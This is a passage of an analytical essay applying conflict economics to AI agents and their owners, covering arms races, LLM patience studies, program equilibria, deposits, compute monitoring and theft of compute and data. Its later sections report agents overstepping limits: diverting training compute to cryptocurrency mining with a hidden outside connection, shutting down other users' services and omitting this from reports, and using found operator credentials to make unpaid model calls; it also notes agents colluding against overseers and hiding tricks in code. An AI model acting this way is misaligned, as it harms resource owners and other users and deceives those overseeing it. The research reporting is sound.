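Destruction is one of the main reasons to settle, and much of the destruction in a human war is loss of life. A fight between agents kills nobody, and an attack through software may leave the processors in working order. If φ is close to 1, even a fairly impatient party gains by fighting a rival it can permanently remove.

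Research on armed drones offers a human comparison. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, the political scientist Amy Zegart argues that continuing to fight is a harder test of a government's resolve than risking its soldiers, and that drones make it easier to continue because they "won't have families or come back in coffins" (quoted in Roll Call's *The Drone Debate*, 2015). Her argument challenges the long-held idea that a threat is most credible when the government making it has something to lose, such as its soldiers' lives. She later surveyed 259 foreign military officers and found that such signals were less credible than theorists had assumed.

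If she is right, fighting without casualties makes war more attractive, but it also strengthens the threat that keeps an unarmed peace, because a victim that loses no lives can keep retaliating for a long time. The survey covers officers' opinions, though, and gives little information about how their governments would behave. Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* reports that Zegart also expects the threat to work mainly against opponents without drones, but two owners of AI agents would both be able to fight without casualties.

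Other researchers doubt that drones are good for making threats at all. Grieco and Hutto, quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021), studied the use of drones against terrorists. They concluded that drones make it harder to send a clear threat and to assure an opponent that the attacker will hold back if it complies. The same problem could arise between agents, because a party that loses almost nothing by striking will find it hard to convince others that it won't strike.

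### What owners still lose

An obvious objection is that owners suffer even if agents don't. A fight interrupts paid work, drives customers away and may bring lawsuits. Suppose that a war costs each side an extra amount C, whoever wins. With R = 10 and m = 1, war beats armed peace if

5 × δ/(1 − δ) > 5 × (1 − φ) + C

If no output is destroyed and C is 10, or two rounds of consumption under armed peace, the threshold value of δ for war rises from zero to 0.67. But a very patient party can still prefer war despite large losses. If δ is 0.99, C would have to be at least 495, or 99 rounds of consumption, to deter war. If each round lasts a day, that is more than three months of an owner's income.

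Permanent damage to resources deters patient parties better than temporary damage does, because it leaves the winner with less to work with in every later round. At m = 1, a war that permanently destroys more than half of all resources is never worthwhile, whatever the value of δ. Bombing data centres could do that much damage, but an attack that only takes over the machines probably would not. Whether the hardware survives may therefore matter more than whether there are casualties.

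### Coming back from a backup

Backups might restore the hopeful case, since an owner can restart an agent that an attacker has deleted. But the restarted agent needs compute to run on, and the winner may have taken most of it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that their argument still holds if the loser returns much weaker than the winner.

The model can show how weak that is. Suppose again that each side starts with 10 units of compute and m = 1. After a fight, the loser still has r units that its owner kept somewhere safe, and the winner has the other 20 − r. Both then arm in every later round, with no second decisive war. If r is 5 or less, the loser's best choice is to put all of it into arms. The winner chooses its own arms, G, to make

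G/(G + r) × (20 − r − G)

as large as possible. The best choice is G = √(20r) − r, which leaves the winner consuming 20 × (1 − √(r/20))² in each round. The last column below assumes that a war destroys half of current output.

| Compute the loser keeps (r) | Winner's later consumption per round | δ needed for unarmed peace | War beats armed peace if δ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | Peace fails at any δ | 0.33 |
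| 1 | 12.1 | Peace fails at any δ | 0.47 |
| 2 | 9.4 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.67 | War never pays |

A loser that keeps half of its original compute can punish a raider as severely as a loser that keeps all its compute and loses only its output. This is another example of Hirshleifer's paradox of power, in which a poor party that puts everything into arms can take a lot from a rich one. The winner is better off than under unarmed peace only if the loser keeps less than about 1.7 units of compute.

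In this example, backups discourage fighting even though they make defeat less serious. The winner must keep arming against a restored rival, which lowers the winner's payoff by more than survival raises the loser's.

The result depends on how well a small force can fight. If m = 2, a winner facing a rival with 2 units consumes about 11.3 per round, more than the 10 it would get from an unarmed peace, so it gains from the raid. An attacker would also look for the backups and try to stop the loser from renting new machines. A stored copy of the software alone would therefore do little to deter an attack. An owner with compute at several unrelated providers, or enough money out of the attacker's reach to rent more, would be much harder to remove.

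### How patient are language models?

The patience of AI agents therefore matters, and researchers have tried to measure it. Most ask a language model to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later.

Early results suggested that language models were very impatient. According to *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023), GPT-3.5 took the earlier payment whatever the amounts. One estimate put the annual discount rate of early GPT models at about 170% to 220%. At 200%, a dollar received in a year is worth 33 cents today. But even that rate gives a δ of 0.997 if rounds last a day, well above the thresholds for both peace and war. If agents deal with one another at least daily, it hardly matters whether a questionnaire shows them to be more or less patient than people.

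Newer models look patient on the same kind of test. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave several models a 27-question test that psychologists use on people. The test assumes that a delay of D days divides a reward's value by 1 + kD, so a lower k means more patience. Claude and Gemini each had a k of 0.0016, compared with 0.013 for people. At those rates, $100 in a year is worth $63 today to the two models and $17 to people.

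Closer testing made the answers look much less like a stable preference. Rios-Sialer and colleagues took two small Qwen models and raised the later reward until the choice changed. One model chose $31 today over $620 in a week. The other, playing a patient in treatment for heroin addiction, chose $54 in 117 days over $54 immediately. In some cases the model's reasoning favored one option but its answer was the other.

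Larger models did better, but not uniformly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models either $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years. When they set no deadline, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the later sum 94% of the time and GPT-5.4 chose it 88% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 always chose the later sum when the question listed it second, but only 23% of the time when the question listed it first. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise found that most models' choices did not fit any consistent way of discounting rewards for delay. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports a smooth discount curve for GPT-4o, but its main analysis excluded models that answered inconsistently.

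### Patience that the owner sets

A short instruction can change how patient a model appears. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which children can eat one sweet now or wait for two. Across 19,200 runs of one Gemini model, the agent waited the full 20 imaginary minutes in 76% of them. The odds of giving in at any minute were 66 times as high for agents told they were children as for those told they were adults. Agents with no assigned age or craving for sweets almost always waited. They had little reason to give in, since the researchers simply told them that another minute had passed.

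Not every model follows such instructions. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, told 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. Only two, both reasoning models, shifted strongly as instructed, and GPT-4o became less patient when told to think of the future. Those two also made patient choices when told to act as an AI. Owners with access to a model's internals can also try changing its internal activity, which Rios-Sialer and colleagues did in a small model, raising the odds of a long-term answer about 3.4 times.

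Choices about imaginary money may not predict what agents do to one another, so repeated games are better evidence. The results conflict:

- In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), most models cooperated more when the researchers gave them a higher discount factor, and reasoning models showed the effect most clearly.
- In *CoopEval* (2026), the chance of another round made little difference to cooperation between agents that met repeatedly.
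- In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Gemini always defected when the chance of the game ending after each round was 75%, as theory recommends, while OpenAI's model always cooperated.

Researchers have observed low discount rates in newer models' answers to one questionnaire, but it is still an assumption that agents would act on those rates when they hold property.

The games also cover only half of the theory, because a player that suffers a defection in a prisoner's dilemma is still there in the next round and can retaliate. Researchers have not yet given language-model agents the choice that McBride and Skaperdas gave people, where fighting today can weaken a rival for the rest of the game.

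## Enforceable agreements not to arm

Two parties could keep the peace without patience if they could bind themselves not to arm. In the two-party model with m = 1, each side has 10 units of resources, puts 5 into arms and consumes 5. With a binding agreement to hold no arms, each would consume all 10. The gain from an agreement is larger when contests are more decisive (higher m), because each side consumes R/(m + 1) without an agreement and R, its full resources, with one. At m = 2, an agreement would triple consumption.

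The models rule out agreements not to arm because nobody can enforce them. The table reduces the problem to a choice between arming and not arming. A party with only token arms can take everything from an unarmed rival and end up with almost 20.

| | Second party unarmed | Second party armed |
|---|---|---|
| **First party unarmed** | 10 each | First 0, second 20 |
| **First party armed** | First 20, second 0 | 5 each |

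The choice to arm is a prisoner's dilemma, since each side does better by arming whatever the other does. *CoopEval* points out that neither talking beforehand nor a commitment by one side alone changes this. A party that bound itself not to arm would lose its output. Each side's commitment has to depend on the other's, and software offers some new ways to arrange that.

### Programs that read each other

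Suppose each owner lets a program decide whether to arm, and each program can read the other's code before acting. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. The paper's solution to the prisoner's dilemma is a program that compares the other party's code with its own. If the two are identical, the program cooperates, which here means holding no arms, and otherwise it arms.

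If both owners submit this program, the texts match and each consumes 10. An owner who submits anything else faces an armed rival and gets at most 5. Neither owner can gain by changing only its own program, so the two programs form what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. The agreement works even if the owners meet only once, because it doesn't rely on later retaliation.

Tennenholtz also proves, more generally, that an outcome can be a program equilibrium as long as each party gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the arms model, a rival does the most damage by putting all 10 of its units into arms. The best reply is to arm with 4.1 units, which gives the other party 1.7 units to consume. An agreement that gave one party 18 units and the other 2 would therefore be as stable as an equal one.

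Exact matching is also fragile, because two owners could end up fully armed if their programs differ only in the name of one variable. One alternative is a program that cooperates if it can prove, within some limit on the proof's length, that the other program will cooperate with it. The reasoning looks circular when two such programs meet, but Andrew Critch and colleagues showed that they cooperate if the limit is high enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have since built a version of this theory that a computer can check (*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, 2026).

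A program can also simulate the other program and copy what it does. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each cooperates without simulating with a small probability. If that probability is 5%, the chain ends after about 20 steps on average. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains why this simple version fails with three parties. Each program then has to simulate the other two, so each simulation starts 1.9 more on average and their number keeps growing.

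Language models can already read strategic code fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time on code with comments and class names removed, and 84% on code with every name scrambled.

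That may be accurate enough for an arms agreement. Suppose that an owner submits a program that secretly arms, and that the rival fails to notice with probability x. The cheat gets 20 if the rival misses it and 5 if the rival notices and arms too. Cheating pays if

20x + 5(1 − x) > 10

or if x is more than one-third. But nobody had written the programs in this test to deceive a reader, and a cheat would choose code that is hard to read. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write programs against each other, and told some of them to mislead opponents through their code. The deceptive agents did not score much better than their opponents. These agents all ran on one 2025 model, and newer models are probably better both at hiding a trick and at finding one.

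### Commitments that depend on commitments

A program is one device that can bind its owner. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of a divorcing couple who each hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. If the lawyers know each other's types, a flexible lawyer is never a worse choice than a tough one, and two flexible lawyers reach a settlement.

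Such commitments need careful wording. In another of their examples, two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, and no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Similarly, two owners who each promised to hold one more unit of arms than the other could not both keep their promises. If each instead promised to match the other's arms, they could keep their promises either by both arming or by both disarming.

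Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the other party's commitment rather than its eventual action. For example, an owner could promise to hold no arms if the rival has signed the same promise, and 5 units otherwise, which always determines how many arms the owner holds. Kalai and colleagues prove that two players with suitable devices can reach any outcome that gives each at least its secure minimum, even though both remain free not to commit. However, they describe their devices as mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life.

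### Deposits

Many owners would refuse to show a rival their code, but they could secure the agreement with deposits instead. Each party pays money into a smart contract, and a party that breaks the agreement loses its deposit. Neither deposit should take effect until both parties have signed, because a one-sided promise would again leave the other side free to arm.

Arming against an unarmed rival gains 10. If the victim detects it with probability q and the cheat then loses a deposit of D, the agreement holds if

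q × D ≥ 10

If the victim detects cheating half the time (q = 1/2), the deposit must be at least 20, which is what a party consumes in two peaceful rounds. The minimum falls to 11.1 if the victim detects cheating nine times in ten, and rises to 100 if it detects it one time in ten. The same condition applies to deterring a raid by threatening a penalty, but here the contract already holds the money, so a party that cheats can't avoid paying by disappearing or opening a new account.

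Parties need larger deposits when they have savings that a rival could seize, although a raider cannot take money held in a secure contract. Suppose each party has saved 1,000 and deposits D. A raider can then gain 10 plus the 1,000 − D that its rival still holds. If q is one-half, each party must deposit about 673.

False alarms can make the agreement not worth signing. Deposits, like other penalties, have to be larger when they sometimes fall on the innocent. If q is 50% and an honest party has a 10% chance each round of losing its deposit by mistake, the required deposit rises from 20 to 25. The honest party then expects to lose 2.5 a round, half of what it gains from disarmament. Once the chance of a mistake exceeds about 17%, both sides would do better with no agreement. The contract could pay forfeited deposits to the victim instead of destroying them, but then each party would profit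 from framing the other.

A smart contract also can't detect what happens inside a data centre, so someone has to report that a party has armed, and that person could lie or take a bribe. The deposits are worth stealing, and Xiao and colleagues' agents found flaws that would let them empty some contracts.

### Checking the code and the compute

An owner could show its rival a peaceful program and run a different one. The usual proposal for preventing this is hardware attestation. A processor computes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The rival checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed program.

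This requires both sides to trust the manufacturer, and an owner with physical access to the processor might extract the key. A fingerprint also shows only which program is running. That is useful if the program is a few lines long, but nobody can reliably predict what a language model will do by inspecting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Owners might do better to leave the agent out of the agreement and give control of its money and machines to a short program that both sides can read.

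Even partial information about each other can help agents cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that receive only a belief about which program they face. An agent might form such a belief by questioning the other agent or by knowing which model the other runs on. In their experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency made more cooperation possible. They also see a danger in this, because agents that can read one another could collude against the people overseeing them.

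Attestation covers only the machines an owner reveals. To find the others, a rival or an inspector would have to monitor compute, for example by tracking processor sales, electricity use and cloud accounts. An owner could still rent machines under another name or break into someone else's, and even a few hidden machines would be enough to defeat an unarmed rival.

The parties can make hidden arms less useful by each openly keeping some arms. Suppose the agreement allows each side A units. If one side cheats while the other keeps A units, the cheat does best by arming with √(20A) − A units, which lets it consume (√20 − √A)².

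| Arms allowed on each side | Consumption if both comply | Consumption of a cheat | Deposit needed if victims detect half of cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 9 | 12.1 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 8 | 9.4 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7.5 | 1.0 |

Allowing each side one unit of arms reduces each side's consumption by a tenth but cuts the deposit by more than two-thirds. If checking is poor, partial disarmament may be the best agreement available.

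Even a perfect count of processors wouldn't show what they are used for, because the same processor can switch between productive work and attack. Arms of this kind are visible only when someone uses them, so monitors would have to look at what each machine is doing, which might expose customers' data and trade secrets. They would also have to judge intentions, because an agent searching for software flaws may plan to fix or exploit them.

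An agreement could instead forbid attacks but allow preparations. In the deposit condition, q would then be the chance of identifying the raider, and attacks can be hard to attribute. The parties could also restrict machines to approved software, but someone would have to approve every new program, and businesses change their software constantly.

### Committing to a threat

A party that can bind itself to keeping the peace can also bind itself to carrying out a threat. Kalai and colleagues credit Thomas Schelling with observing that a player can gain by committing in advance to a fixed strategy, for example by giving an agent an irreversible instruction.

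Suppose one party commits first to putting all 10 of its units into arms unless its rival stays unarmed and hands over 8 of the 10 units it produces. A rival that refuses can get at most 1.7, so it does better to comply and keep 2. The first party then consumes 18. The threat works because the first party can't back down, even though carrying it out would leave it with only 4.1.

The rival could protect itself by committing earlier never to pay, because the other party would then have no reason to make the threat. But when software can commit in milliseconds, both parties may try to commit first. If both make threats they can't withdraw, they put everything into arms and produce nothing.

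| | Second party makes no threat | Second party threatens |
|---|---|---|
| **First party makes no threat** | 10 each | First 2, second 18 |
| **First party threatens** | First 18, second 2 | 0 each |

Game theorists call this game Chicken. If neither party can tell what the other will do, then in one equilibrium each threatens 80% of the time and has an expected payoff of 3.6.

Agreeing to limit the damage when both sides threaten each other can backfire. If mutual threats leave each side with a payoff of 1 instead of 0, threatening becomes less risky. In the new equilibrium, each side threatens 89% of the time and expects a payoff of only 2.9.

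Research on safe Pareto improvements looks for agreements that avoid this problem. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that leaves every player better off, however they would have played the original. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), players can make joint, binding commitments to replace the game with one that has the same structure but better outcomes. Because the structure is the same, the players have no new reason to make threats. They also don't have to resolve disagreements about who would have won, which often prevent them from settling on a division.

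The method requires outcomes that can be improved for both parties. In the Chicken game above, the parties already share all 20 units unless both threaten, so the other outcomes can't be improved for both. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) considers another kind of agreement that could help here. If the parties can credibly reveal how they would have played, they can commit to act on that information. Two agents that would both have threatened could then take 1 each instead of 0, while every other outcome stays the same. But an agent that expects this agreement might adopt a more aggressive plan, and checking its original plan means verifying its code again.

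### Contracts and mediators in experiments

*CoopEval* tested whether language-model agents would use such agreements if enforcement were guaranteed. Six models played four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, and were told to maximise their own points. In some games they could sign a contract that moved points between players depending on their actions. In others they could hand their decision to a mediator, a program that acts for everyone who delegates to it and can treat those who stay out differently. The agents proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use.

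The experiments also included repeated games with the same partner, and a reputation system in which partners changed but agents could see each new partner's past behaviour. In the table, 0% means that everyone defects and 100% that everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results after a simulation in which users switched to the best-scoring models.

| Rule added | Average payoff | Payoff after switching |
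|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including records of partners' earlier partners | 23% | Not measured |
| Reputation, partners' own records only | 32% | Not measured |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

In theory, all of these rules can support full cooperation, so the differences come from how the models used them. GPT-4o, the oldest model, often failed to delegate to the mediator. Contracts also divided the gains unevenly. The two Gemini models averaged more than the full-cooperation payoff, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about 56% of it.

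The software carried out every contract and could detect every action, so the experiment left out the problems of hidden compute and false code. It provides good evidence that self-interested agents will sign a useful agreement, but little evidence about whether they could police one.

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, used a more realistic setting. Eighteen agents running DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. They traded by barter, and an agent could accept goods without delivering anything in return. After 50 of the 200 rounds, the researchers began adding programs that always cheated, until there were 16. The table shows the average earnings of the honest agents under six of the eight sets of rules.

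| Rule added | Rounds 1–50, no added cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to drop trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| None | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Court | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Sanctions by other agents | 189 | 160 | 685 |

If both sides gave a trade to the mediator, neither could cheat. The mediator was free, and agents used it for 58% of trades. The court charged 1 unit for a complaint and fined a guilty agent 5 units. Under the sanctions rule, an agent could spend 1 unit to make another lose 3, but most of the benefit of punishing a cheat went to other agents.

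Ng and Shen conclude that preventing cheating works better than punishing it. But the court and the sanctions were far behind even before the researchers added any cheats, so much of the gap must have another cause. The mediator's lead over having no rule is more convincing, because it grew from 41 in the first 50 rounds to 124 in the last 50. Ng and Shen ran each set of rules only once, with one model. When they later gave the cheats a language model and told them to sabotage the market, honest agents' earnings rose by 14%, which may show how much single runs vary. The most effective attack, which mixed true facts about past trades with unverifiable claims about motives, cut earnings by 13%.

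Contracts worked best in *CoopEval*, but in the marketplace they did worse than having no rule. *CoopEval*'s agents voted on one contract for each game and then only had to accept or reject it. In the marketplace, agents had to negotiate a new contract for each trade, and they made less than a quarter as many trades as they did with no rule. They also broke 21% of the contracts that came due, despite a penalty worth twice the value of one unit of goods. The penalty was the same for every contract, so breaking one that covered several units may have been profitable. These results favour a single standing agreement on arms, with a deposit that grows with what a party could gain by cheating.

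A mediator could also enforce disarmament. Each owner could give it control of a known quantity of compute. If both did, the mediator would put all of that compute into production. If only one did, the mediator would arm on that owner's behalf. The owners' programs wouldn't have to match, but both owners would have to trust whoever runs the mediator. Hyland-Wood and colleagues make this point about Ng and Shen's result, because in their own simulated town the host prevented crime only when it was honest.

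## Compute, energy and information as things to take

In the model, whatever one side takes, the other side loses. Economists call such goods rival. If a thief takes over a processor for an hour, the owner loses that hour. A file is nonrival, because any number of parties can use copies at once. Much of what AI agents hold is information, so a thief could often take a copy and the owner would lose only exclusive use.

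### What an agent could take

| Target | What the owner loses | What the owner can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Processors, energy and bandwidth | Their use while the thief has them | The machine, but not the lost hours |
| Money | The whole sum | Whatever a court or an exchange can freeze |
| Data, model weights and methods | The advantage of being the only one to have them | Nothing for certain, because the thief may keep copies |
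| Passwords and keys | Whatever they unlock | Control, if the owner changes them in time |

An agent takes energy mainly by running work on someone else's machine, and the owner pays for the electricity. Nobody can store processor time, so a thief that wants lasting wealth has to turn it into something else, for example by mining cryptocurrency.

A bank password is information, and the owner can still log in after a thief has copied it. But the money in the account is rival, so a thief who uses the password to take it causes the same loss as any other thief.

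Information also varies in how much value it loses when others have it. *Pricing the Unpriced Asset* (2026), which proposes a way to value data in company accounts, rates data from 0 (nonrival) to 1 (perfectly rival). Public weather data is near 0. Health data may be near 1, because of privacy rules and its value to competitors.

### When the thief leaves the original behind

Suppose that a thief copies information worth V to its owner. Both can then use it, and each gets a share a of its former value. The thief gains aV and the owner loses (1 − a)V. In the earlier deterrence game, keeping thieves away altogether was worth the owner's while only if the attack advantage, θ, was at most L/(2A), where L is the owner's loss and A is the thief's gain. Here that becomes

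θ ≤ (1 − a)/(2a)

If a = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5, the same as for ordinary theft. If a = 0.8, it falls to 0.125, so full deterrence is worthwhile only if a unit of defence is as effective as at least eight units of attack. The next table applies the game to property worth 100, with θ = 0.5.

| Property | Thief's gain | Owner's loss | Owner's defence | Chance of theft | Joint value after a theft |
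|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival good | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0% | 100 |
| Information, a = 0.2 | 20 | 80 | 10 | 0% | 40 |
| Information, a = 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 0% | 100 |
| Information, a = 0.8 | 80 | 20 | 2.5 | 75% | 160 |

Thieves take information more readily if it keeps its value when shared. Its owner loses little from a theft and so spends little on preventing one. The theft also does less damage, and at a = 0.8 the owner and the thief together end up with more than the owner had alone.

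Some information loses most of its value once a second party has it. For example, a trading strategy may stop working if a rival copies it. But a thief would gain so little from copying such information that the owner could deter it with little effort.

### Who would pay to create it?

These figures take the information as given, although somebody had to pay to create it. At a = 0.8, the owner spends 2.5 on defence and has a 75% chance of losing 20, so it can expect 82.5 from information that would be worth 100 if secure. It would therefore not spend 90 to create the information, even though the owner and the thief together could expect 127.5 from it after subtracting what both spend on the contest. A count of thefts would miss this loss because the information is never created.

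The problem gets worse as more parties make copies. If each new copy cuts the value to every holder by a fifth, ten copies leave the owner with about 11 of the original 100, while all 11 holders together have 118. *Pricing the Unpriced Asset* notes that data licences can similarly lose value as an owner grants more of them.

The owner could respond by selling access. In the example with a = 0.8, the thief spends 15 on its attack and can expect a profit of 45. Buying a copy worth 80 for less than 35 would leave it with more than that. The owner expects 82.5 if it faces the attack and would keep 80 after sharing, so it gains from selling at any price above 2.5. Any price between 2.5 and 35 is therefore better for both, and neither has to arm. An owner that doesn't need payment could publish the information, as developers of open-weight models do with their model files, so that nobody has a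 reason to break in for it.

Selling information works less well if the buyer can resell copies, since under anarchy no court would stop the resale. Owners may also refuse to sell even when the law protects them. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020) argues that society gains when many firms use the same data, but that firms may hoard it for fear that a competitor will use it to displace them.

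*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises a model that compares three rules for data. If firms own the data, they share too little. If consumers own it and can sell it cheaply to many firms, the outcome is close to the best possible. If the government bans sales to protect privacy, society can end up worse off than under either form of ownership. All three rules need someone to enforce them. Without enforcement, firms would fear theft as well as competition, and would probably have even more reason to keep data secret.

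### Agents that take compute

*Let It Flow* (2025) gives direct evidence of an agent taking compute without permission. The agent's developers were training it on Alibaba Cloud when the cloud's firewall began to report suspicious traffic from the training servers. They first suspected an ordinary break-in, but then matched the alerts to moments when the agent was running code. The agent had diverted processors meant for its training to mining cryptocurrency, and had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. Neither action was requested or needed for its tasks.

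This agent took compute from its own developers. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 268 cases to see whether agents would also take resources from other users' tasks. In each case, a program was already doing useful work when an agent received a task that needed the same memory, disk space, network port or other resource. The agent could stop the program, but nobody had authorised it to do so.

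In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its own task and left the other task broken. In one case, a user asked GPT-5.5 to start a training job on an available processor. The agent found another service using the processor, shut that service down, and reported only that training was running. Successful takeovers ranged from 25% of runs for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61% for Qwen3.8-Max. Telling agents to avoid affecting existing work lowered the average only to 38%. In about a third of the deliberate takeovers that succeeded, the agent mentioned neither the conflict nor what it had done about it in its final report.

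Xie and colleagues designed the cases as a stress test, so the figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Only ten cases involved graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. The programs had no way to resist or retaliate, so the results are good evidence that agents will take undefended resources, but they don't show how much defence would deter agents. The results also support narrow permissions, since an agent without the power to stop other programs could not have taken over resources in this way.

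### Keys to other people's compute

An agent can sometimes get compute by finding credentials. *RSIGym* (2026) tested agents that had a fixed budget for improving another AI model. In one run, Claude Opus 5 searched its own settings and found the credentials its operators used to pay for running it. It used them to send requests to about 14 other models, and checked its balance before and after each request to confirm that it wasn't being charged. A second agent monitoring the run reported this, and the researchers stopped Claude after 15 successful requests, worth about six cents in total.

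The sum was trivial, but the method could work with a much larger account, and human thieves already use it. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* reports that Pillar Security Research recorded about 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026 in a campaign to hijack companies' AI systems and resell access to them. That figure counts attacks whether or not they succeeded. The victim may have to pay for every request the thief makes (Business Standard, 2026).

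A thief that resells access at a discount gains less than the victim pays. In the deterrence game, that makes strong defence more worthwhile for the owner. The owner can also cancel a stolen key, but not a stolen file. However, a key can lead to files. According to Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*, 60% of the attack traffic by the end of January came from a separate group looking for servers that connect AI systems to companies' internal files and databases.

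Attackers can also use stolen compute to steal more. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found in an isolated test network that when an attack runs on machines already taken, each further machine costs the attacker nothing.

### Copying a model through its answers

The most valuable information an AI company owns is probably its models. Someone who stole a model's weights would have a complete copy. A slower method is distillation, which involves asking the model many questions and training another model on the answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions.

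Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. According to Anthropic, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Resellers ran the accounts in large networks and replaced any that Anthropic banned, so bans did little to deter them. Anthropic has an interest in the dispute because it competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling chips to China.

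In September 2026, three US agencies made a broader accusation, naming six Chinese companies that they said had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, MeriTalk reports. China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). Distillation itself is not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors, so it is disputed whether this copying counts as theft.

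Sources also disagree about how much the copier gains. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, explains that distillation can preserve selected skills but can't reproduce everything a leading model can do. One US official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and also credited advances in engineering, algorithms and data.

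Even partial copying can be hard to deter. If a partial copy is worth 40 to the copier and costs the owner 10 in lost sales, the threshold is 10/(2 × 40), or 0.125, the same as for a complete copy with a = 0.8. The owner might lose much more than 10 if the copy took many of the owner's customers.

Better defences may just move copying to other companies' models. After Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences, many Chinese developers turned to Google's Gemini, according to The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. Part of one owner's gain from defence can therefore be a loss to another.

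Evidence on the incentive to create is thinner. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, cited by AsiaOne, warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work, but they were concerned about innovation by the copiers, not by the companies they copied. Copying has not stopped those companies from investing so far, since Anthropic's spending on compute has risen steeply. Anthropic might have spent more if nobody could copy its models, but we cannot observe that.

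### Crowding without theft

Agents can also waste a rival resource without stealing it. The agents that flooded a job queue at Anthropic made 2.4 million requests in one run to get 117 jobs accepted, or about 20,500 requests per accepted job.

The free places in the queue had no owner, and every agent had permission to ask for one, so no agent took anything that belonged to another. A lock would not have helped, and punishing one agent for doing what all the others did would have made little sense. By contrast, when agents in another of Anthropic's experiments disabled one another's accounts, they took away access that the others already had.

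The requests still resemble arms, because each one raises an agent's own chance of getting a place and lowers everyone else's. Suppose that ten agents compete for places worth 100 in total, that each agent's share equals its share of the requests, and that a request costs c. If all ten make the same number of requests and X is the total, one more request gains an agent 100 × 0.9/X. The agents keep adding requests until this equals c, so

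c × X = 90

If a request costs 0.01, they make 9,000 requests, and if it costs 0.0001, they make 900,000. Either way, they spend 90 to win places worth 100. Software makes requests very cheap, which may be why there were so many in the experiment.

The remedy is to assign places, for example by turns, quotas or a price. If the host sold the places, the agents would pay the host and have no reason to flood the system. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but adds that the forum's success would depend on the model and its instructions.

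Prices don't prevent agents from shutting each other out. In an experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three agents competed for limited processor hours and could pay for priority. One reasoned that if it helped a second agent finish early, the two of them could use up the remaining cheap hours without stealing any, leaving none for the third.

*ClashBench* suggests that agents are less likely to take a resource that they can share. Agents deliberately interfered in 27% of runs when two tasks could run together but only more slowly, and in 84% when both tasks needed something that only one could have, such as the same network port. Crowding may therefore be more common than takeovers for divisible resources such as processor time, and less common for resources that agents can't divide.

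### Are chips and power the prizes that matter?

If chips and power stay scarce, rival resources might be the main thing worth taking. A thief that copies a model still needs processors to run it. Anthropic points out that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, and Reuters found that it doesn't remove the need for computing power.

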